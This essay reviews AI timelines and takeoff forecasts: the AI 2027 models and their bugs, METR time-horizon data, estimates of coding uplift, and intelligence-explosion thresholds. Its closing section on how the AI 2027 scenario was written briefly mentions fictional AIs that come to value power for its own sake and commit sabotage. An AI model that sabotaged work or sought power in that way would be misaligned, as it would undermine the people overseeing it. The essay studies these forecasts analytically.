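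titotal found another problem in how the models handle AI's help with research. Run backwards, the equation implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in the same equation. They had meant to extrapolate only the extra speed due to AI (the multiplier minus 1), but the code extrapolated the whole multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error made the Superhuman Coder arrive about nine months too early in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The intended equation never falls below 1 in the past, so it would have avoided most of titotal's objection.

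The benchmark half of "benchmarks and gaps" had less influence than its name suggests, because the code used dates that each forecaster had chosen instead of the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland's 80% interval ran to January 2031. titotal also objected to the assumed ceiling of 2.0, because a curve fitted without that assumption levelled off near the current score. Lifland had the better argument about the ceiling, since the benchmark's reference solutions already scored 1.0. He defended adjusting the dates by judgement, but agreed that the explanation should have included this.

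A graph on the *AI 2027* site was wrong. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two earliest models. The caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the forecasting model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from that model. Lifland told titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. But Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it online and compared new AI systems with it as weak evidence for the forecast. When Lifland plotted simulations in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, they didn't resemble the graph, and he apologised.

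titotal and Lifland still disagreed about the standard a published forecast should meet. titotal thought that a model with so many guessed parameters, and so little testing against past data, gave a false impression of rigour. Lifland called it the "least bad" model available and thought publishing it was better than leaving the reasoning hidden. He agreed to clarify that even the "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially once AI helps with research, and he dropped one argument for superexponential growth that titotal had shown to count against it. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer about intuitive judgement because he feared readers would dismiss the model altogether, but the page has carried one since December 2025.

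Other readers divided along similar lines. One thought the models were useful mainly for checking that the authors' expectations didn't contradict known trends. Lifland replied that the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's minds and was a large part of why Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's work but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

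Later revisions mostly support titotal's criticism of the model's quality. In May 2025, Lifland corrected how it handled diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement in software to take more research than the last. This correction alone delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and by eight months in the other. A replacement model in December delayed the date by several more years, and the group attributed more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence.

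### The AI Futures Model

The April time-horizon model treated horizon growth largely as a function of time. The group's December 2025 model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), makes growth depend on effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The group estimates that GPT-5 had about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4.

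The calculation for the Automated Coder has four steps:

1. Estimate from METR's data how the 80% horizon rises with effective compute.
2. Choose the horizon that would count as automated coding, and read off the effective compute it requires.
3. Project the leading company's computing power, staff and software progress, including the help that its own AIs give.
4. Find the date on which effective compute reaches the required level.

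This structure lets a forecaster examine what happens if investment or chip production slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), a separate analysis, reports that OpenAI's research computing and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. In the paper's model, slower growth in computing power causes a proportional slowdown in the growth of the time horizon. If the growth rate of computing power halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight months.

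With Lifland's inputs at their medians, the new model puts the arrival of the Superhuman Coder about five years later than the superexponential version of the April model did. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it can fully automate coding. New estimates of how the time horizon will progress, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of the computing power needed for experiments each add roughly one year. The April model had included only researchers' labour, so it did not account for how a shortage of computing power could limit the number of ideas a company can test.

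Two inputs still involve much guesswork. One is the horizon that counts as automated coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered Kokotajlo's figure from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also just shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that rate, assuming exponential growth, the lower horizon alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

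The other is how much easier each doubling gets. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect in his own test. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved his date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the recent four-month doubling time. METR's alternative model has only eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons to set the date.

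Both forecasters adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes he might have missed and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April, and errors found later suggest he was right to. Kokotajlo added one year, although his intuition favoured an earlier date than the model's.

### How far the time horizon still reaches

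METR can no longer confidently measure the newest models' horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 version of METR's test, explains that the revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. But by May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached the test's 16-hour limit. A higher result shows that a model has passed this limit, but it can't reliably show by how much or whether growth is speeding up. The 80% horizon should remain measurable for longer because, at the ratios above, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 1.5 to 3 hours.

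Adding longer tasks would help, but METR must pay skilled people to complete them, so longer tasks cost more. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether growth was accelerating. His target of one year of work, or 2,000 hours, is 125 times the present limit.

The existing figures have weaknesses too. Kokotajlo suspected that METR had used more skilled people for the longer tasks, which would mean that an hour isn't the same unit along the whole scale. METR's curve-fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon even when it improves on some tasks and gets worse on none.

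The choice of tasks may matter more than either problem. METR needs tasks that a computer can grade, which is one reason they are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AIs can complete. Lifland's 10-year target was one way to allow for this, but it is hard to say whether 10 years is right.

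### Adding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the level at which coding counts as automated. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it gave the most weight to coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the part that AI adds, which is uplift minus 1. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the coders, and D is the time uplift minus 1 takes to double, then the time until AI could replace the coders is D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

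Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20, and five months for uplift minus 1 to double. Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The full AI Futures Model gives a target of 32 in the median case, but the group thought this was a little high because AIs may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Raising the target to 32 would add less than four months, so the choice of target matters much less here than it does for time horizons.

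The full model treats coding as a collection of tasks of varying difficulty and calculates the uplift from the share of tasks that AIs can do. Forecasters set the present uplift, how fast it is growing, and how task difficulty varies. The model then calculates the capability level at which human coders would no longer be needed. In this model, the doubling time shortens as full automation approaches.

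The weakest assumption is that the trend will last. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suggested that AI's reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Engineers would then have to keep checking code that AIs can write almost instantly, so uplift would grow more slowly.

Revenue is much easier to measure. The group had already tried a crude extrapolation in December 2025. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that grew 4.1-fold each year, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The August version links the revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the index, so the formula is R = R₀ × 10^(Δ/15), where R₀ is today's revenue and Δ is the gain in points. The index was rising by about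 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess the leading company's revenue when it first automates coding.

That guess is the weakest part of the method, because a company can earn more without better AI, for example by devoting more of its chips to customers or raising its prices. The past growth rate also may not last. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold, so their combined growth rate rose partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. The AI Futures Project expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as its median for the current rate.

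All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident because he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be.

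### Why measures of uplift disagree

Uplift is a good basis for a forecast only if someone can measure it. The most direct way is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign when programmers may use AI and compare how long the work takes. METR ran one in 2025 and found that AI slowed the developers down. The developers overestimated how much it had helped them, which is a reason to distrust surveys.

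In February 2026 METR published newer data, which showed an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This problem will probably get worse as the tools improve, since the programmers who gain the most from them will be the least willing to work without them. The slowdown found in the 2025 study is therefore poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, although the study's finding that people overestimate their gains from AI may still hold.

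Anthropic's staff report much larger effects, such as the fourfold gain in the April 2026 survey. *Wunan's Shortform* cites another Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median gain of twofold but a mean above threefold, so a minority with very high answers can raise the average considerably. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and said it had earlier struggled to get accurate answers to similar questions.

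By October, Anthropic staff were reporting in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff had put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

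Researchers also have to wait for experiments, and the chips to run them are scarce. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

Measuring how much code a company produces avoids the problem of self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although some of his colleagues disagreed. In a common economic formula, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa's conclusion also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which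 is doubtful if AIs write longer code than people do.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, drawing on test scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure measures overall progress, only some of which comes from AI's help, so it can't be compared directly with a programmer's uplift. It also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the report. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends the decision by saying the details could help others go faster.

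For the forecast, the choice between these measures matters a great deal. With a five-month doubling time and a target of 20, today's uplift alone changes the wait as follows:

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's February 2026 range | 44 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's February 2026 range | 33 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate, for research labour as a whole | 24 |
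| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff, October 2026, for all their work | 4 |

Exaggeration affects the doubling time less than it affects the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If they overstated the gain threefold both times, the true uplift rose from about 1.08 to 2, and uplift minus 1 still grew twelvefold. Taken at face value, that growth implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower. If staff exaggerated more in the later survey than in the earlier one, even five months could be too short.

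## Estimating how fast progress goes after coding is automated

Even if an AI writes all of a company's code, people still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. How fast progress goes from there depends on how strong the feedback loop is between AI and AI research. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this loop, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes explicit that the process can repeat, with each system building a more capable successor.

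Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so an intelligence explosion might not follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this.

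### How *AI 2027* estimated takeoff

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would take to close it with a fixed supply of chips. They then divided that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier expected at that stage. Between the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence, they added another milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. On a logarithmic scale of skill, it is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best researcher is above the median one.

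| Milestone reached | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Time with AI's help (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

At a constant multiplier of 5, the four years of human work after the Superhuman Coder would take 9.6 months. But AI keeps improving, so the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. If it rises by the same proportion with each unit of research completed, the calendar time is T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a), where H is the time people would need, a is the multiplier at the start and b is the multiplier at the end. With H = 4 years, a = 5 and b = 25, T is 0.4 years, or just under five months. The 15% chance that the first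 Superhuman Coder is already a Superhuman AI Researcher brings the median down to about four months, so a Superhuman Coder in March 2027 leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2027. The formula also reproduces the medians for the other two gaps.

The human-only time grows about fivefold from each gap to the next, while the multiplier grows five- to tenfold from each milestone to the next. Superintelligence arrives about a year after the Superhuman Coder because the multiplier grows at least as fast as the human-only time. However, the 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human work, and the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

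Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 19 years from two guesses. They assumed that it would take about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best one. That second step increases cumulative research by half, from 10 years' worth to 15. The step from there to the superintelligent researcher is twice as large on the logarithmic scale, so cumulative research must increase by half two more times, to about 34 years' worth, which takes 19 more years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of five, the next step would take 60.

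### Why faster coding speeds up progress by less

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a Superhuman Coder would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic research only five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, if coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, even instant coding would only double the pace of research.

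The estimate is higher than two because automated coding would let the company use its chips differently. It could concentrate them on its most important project without leaving them idle while people wrote code, which might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments might multiply that by 1.2 to 2, fewer wasted runs by another 1.2 to 2, and experiments that test more variables at once by 1.1 to 1.5. However, copies of one AI would share blind spots, which might reduce the speedup by up to 20%. These guesses multiply to a median of 5.8, and the forecasters settled on 5.

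A similar calculation for the Superhuman AI Researcher gave a multiplier of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and chose 25 instead, because two survey-based estimates were 26 and 24. The method's failure here is a reason to also distrust the multiplier of 5 for the previous milestone.

The surveys were small. In one, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their current speed if they lost 90% of their computing power. The forecasters assumed 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing power. They then estimated that if people worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, progress would be only seven times as fast. Similar reasoning with the 60% figure would give about 14 times.

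Overall progress speeds up even less, because better algorithms account for only about half of it. If algorithms improve twice as fast while the supply of chips grows as before, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that AI speeds up overall progress 1.7-fold, which would require algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast. They stress that a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

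### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced these separate guesses with a single set of equations. Coding labour, from people and AIs, and computing power determine how fast the company can run experiments. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue and drawing the right lessons from them, determines how much the company gains from each experiment. Experiment speed and research taste together make up research effort, which improves the software. Better software and more training computation then produce an AI that codes faster and has better taste.

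Two things slow this loop. Once coding is automated, the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Ideas also get harder to find. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest takeoffs in the simulations therefore usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than the last. For example, if the next doubling needs twice as much research effort as the last, it takes 9% less time if taste has improved enough to yield 2.2 times as much from each experiment, but 11% more if taste has improved only 1.8-fold.

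Estimates of how much research taste could improve rest mostly on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with taste alone accounting for about 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred that human taste is far from its limit, and guessed that an AI at the limits of intelligence might gain a factor of 1,000 or more from choosing experiments well.

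The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides some evidence that taste matters. The Decoder reports that contestants made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A researcher who could spot the failures in advance would save much of that time. When METR gave six AI models the same task, starting from a highly optimised version, the models made only small contributions, so the speedrun doesn't show that AIs are close to acquiring this skill.

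In some simulations takeoff takes a few months, and in others it stalls until the company gets more chips. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production, and because companies could shift to research that needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding would be automated.

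### The threshold for a software-only intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses a single number, r, to weigh the speedup from better AI against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1, which is the condition for a *software-only intelligence explosion*.

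To see why, suppose doubling the quality of the software doubles the research the AIs do each month. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 1 this ratio is 1, so every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
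|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 12 months | 7.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 3.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 4 | 41% shorter | Under 2 days | 1.2 years |

Near the threshold, explosive and fading progress differ only modestly at first. At r = 1.1, the tenth doubling takes a little over half as long as the first, and at r = 0.9 it takes twice as long. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good. If r stayed at 1.1 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about eight years. But r must fall as software approaches whatever limits exist, so progress can accelerate for a while and then fade.

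Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess for r, the number of times research speed doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by April 2025. Their own median was 4, based on a guess that people would need five years to get from the median researcher to the best. In those five years, cumulative research grows by half, or about 0.6 of a doubling, and research speeds up about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. If they had guessed ten years, r would be 2.3, close to Davidson's earlier figure.

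### Scarce chips and diminishing returns

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI have argued that r is probably near or below 1 once the calculation includes the need for data and for computing power to run experiments. If r started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before software had become even ten times as efficient, so the explosion would last about three doublings.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The speed of takeoff depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham's co-authors Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu had tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

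Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their multipliers already allow for scarce chips. They also reject the simple use of Amdahl's law, because research is not a fixed list of tasks. Even if running experiments takes up half of research time and doesn't get any faster, an AI that picks much better experiments could still more than double the pace. This is a good answer if such experiments exist and the AI can recognise them. But it makes the forecast depend heavily on research taste, and the evidence for large gains in research taste is the survey of eight friends.

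Diminishing returns to research have been documented for longer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen across a range of industries while its productivity fell. Progress can still accelerate if the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI algorithms have also found diminishing returns, steep enough that progress can't sustain its own acceleration unless better AI feeds back into research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each further unit of progress required more research spending.

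A data shortage might also slow takeoff. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AIs can generate their own training material in mathematics and coding because answers are easy to check. In other fields, they would probably have to learn from far fewer examples, which may require new methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI-generated data to ease the problem. So far it has done so mostly in fields where answers are easy to check, which include much of AI research.

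### How strong the loop is today

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam tried to estimate the strength of the loop from current data. He concluded that it would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

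In Noahpinion's summary, his case rests partly on AIs being able to automate only short research tasks. He also expects diminishing returns, with each gain in capability producing a smaller speed-up and faster progress requiring exponentially more chips and money. His last point, that progress had shown no sign of accelerating, has held up least well, since METR's November assessment found faster progress at Anthropic. That doesn't necessarily mean a self-sustaining loop, though, and critics mentioned in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities.

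Cunningham and colleagues show more explicitly what would have to be true. They break the loop into links and measure each by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. Below 1, progress fades if the supply of people and chips stays fixed, and above 1 it accelerates. Their calculation has three parts:

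- *The return to research.* Software efficiency had roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled, so they set this at 1.
- *The effect of software on capability.* They put it at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per unit of natural logarithm, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- *The effect of capability on research.* They had almost no direct evidence for this link, so they solved for the value that would bring the whole loop to 1.

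Each point on the index was estimated to raise research productivity by about 15%. A gain of 4.5 points therefore roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that range, as they reported, productivity rose by about 9% a point. The loop would then have about 60% of the strength needed to keep progress from slowing, and with a fixed supply of people and chips, each doubling of software would take about a third longer than the last. The true gain per point is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated and engineering is only part of research. If the staff became only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% a point.

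A loop below the threshold still adds to progress. If the loop has 60% strength, a permanent 10% increase in research effort eventually makes software about 10% better than it would have been. The better software raises research effort by another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total increase of about 25%.

In this framework, Naam's estimate would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points, rather than four times. Much of the gap between the estimates of five- to tenfold and less than twofold could therefore come from how much one believes Anthropic's staff.

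Other inputs could change the result just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. Using this estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% figure would exceed. This may make the loop look stronger than it is, because research effort could have grown faster too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

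Recent changes also don't show up in an average over 16 points. The figure in the staff's own reports rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold. If the index rose at its usual pace over that period, that increase is about 14% per point, almost at the threshold.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how more capable AI affects algorithmic progress. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which measurements matter than for determining whether an explosion will happen.

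### Disagreements about evidence and about model structure

AI companies could largely settle some of these disputes with evidence they have or could collect. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AIs for research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to measure how much a shortage of chips limits progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The answers would narrow the range for r and for the present strength of the loop.

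Other disputes are about how to build the model and are harder to settle with today's data. Davidson and *AI 2027* partly disagree about what counts as an improvement in software. Davidson mainly measures how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computation the old algorithm would need to match the new result, which can be far greater. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little.

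The models also limit software efficiency differently. By default, software in GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today, or about 13 doublings. Davidson's default limit is a trillionfold gain, or about 40 doublings. In GATE, investment drives software research, whereas in Davidson's model better software speeds up research directly. An explosion is therefore less likely in GATE even when both models use the same estimates of recent progress.

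Another structural question is whether new algorithms help without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only if the company has enough training computation to use it. Automated researchers could then keep inventing better methods, but AI's capabilities would stop improving until the company acquired more chips. Evidence that past algorithms have helped most at large scales is consistent with this case. That evidence could also mean that companies, expecting ever more chips, never looked for algorithms that do well without additional ones.

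Takeoff might also be narrow. An AI that is excellent at optimising code could speed up the parts of research that are easy to check without speeding up the rest. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency only doubles, and progress then stalls until AI improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts like this, and they think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one in economically useful skills generally. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected much of an AI's research ability to transfer to other fields. If it doesn't, a software-only explosion could occur without producing superintelligence.

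Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test takeoff models and compare them systematically with events, as researchers do in climate modelling. The AI Futures Model has already failed one such comparison. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7 times in November. When METR's assessment implied a speedup that large, Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the inputs and the equations, but couldn't establish which had been wrong.

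## Turning the estimates into a written scenario

A forecaster who expects automated coding in 2027 and superintelligence a year later still has to decide who builds the AI, who steals it and who votes on whether to keep using it. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked through *AI 2027* one period at a time, writing up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process.

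The AI 2027 team denies aiming for any particular ending. Writing forwards makes this easier to believe, because each period has to follow from the one before. The team finished the race ending first. Because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, they then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises and revised it several times. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team also worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

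### Tabletop exercises and reviewers

Commenters on the drafts included dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises. Intelligence Rising, a separate game about the AI race, gives an idea of their format. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), four teams usually play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours. The game's developers report that teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

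It is hard to tell how much the exercises changed *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises informed the scenario, but they don't trace any event in it to a particular exercise when they describe how they wrote it. Exercises are good at producing moves that a single author would miss, but they are poor evidence of how likely those moves are, because the players know that nothing is at stake and the organisers have usually decided beforehand how fast the AI improves.

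### Which parts rest on models

*AI 2027* came with supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland's account to AXRP suggests that the team made only some of these forecasts before writing the story.

| Part of the story | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Computing power | A forecast by Dean, mostly finished early and copied into the story |
| Theft of the AI model Agent-2 | Dean's security forecast, plus judgement about what China would do |
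| Spacing of the milestones | Judgement, partly informed by the takeoff forecast |
| The year 2027 | Kokotajlo's median when drafting began |
| The AIs' goals | The most likely item on a list of hypotheses |
| The committee vote and the treaty | Judgement, informed by exercises and reviewers |

The forecast of computing power has the firmest basis. Dean used chip production, hardware improvements and supply-chain limits to project that the leading company's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year. In the story, training Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 took. The team could adjust such figures late in the process without changing the plot.

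The security forecast, on how well companies can protect their models, matters more to the plot. The theft of Agent-2 keeps China only a few months behind, so the committee feels pressure to continue when staff find signs of sabotage. A forecast can establish that a leading company's defences are probably too weak to stop a determined state, but not that the state will act in February 2027.

The team recognised that it didn't know what goals the AIs would have and wrote out a set of hypotheses, which became the supplement on AI goals. It then used the hypothesis it found most likely in the story, where the AIs come to value power and other things useful for almost any goal for their own sake. Writing the list made the team compare the alternatives, but the choice was still a judgement, and Lifland thought it would probably turn out wrong.

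The timelines model, whose errors took up much of titotal's critique, had little influence on the story's dates. When drafting began, Kokotajlo's median for full automation was 2027. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train them for those. The team built the model later, largely to explain its reasoning. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

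The date in *AI 2027* didn't come from the model, so a bug that moves the model's date by nine months does little to undermine the scenario. For the same reason, the model gives the scenario little independent support. Its equations were mostly a later check on one forecaster's expectations.

### The case for concreteness

A scenario writer has to specify details that an essay can leave out, such as which governments get involved in AI, when, and with what powers. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that writing a complete scenario made them notice questions they had overlooked and change how likely they thought some possibilities were. For example, they tried and failed to write a slowdown ending that allowed more time for safety work, and so learned how much a good outcome depended on solving the safety problem quickly.

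A concrete scenario also lets critics point to the step they reject. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, its later account of what should happen, includes a deal between the United States and China. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to monitor computing power but gives the two countries no procedure for making decisions. Replying on behalf of the team, one commenter welcomed proposals for a better structure, but argued that openness about research and the threat of destroying each other's data centres would already improve on the status quo. The commenter conceded that the case that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

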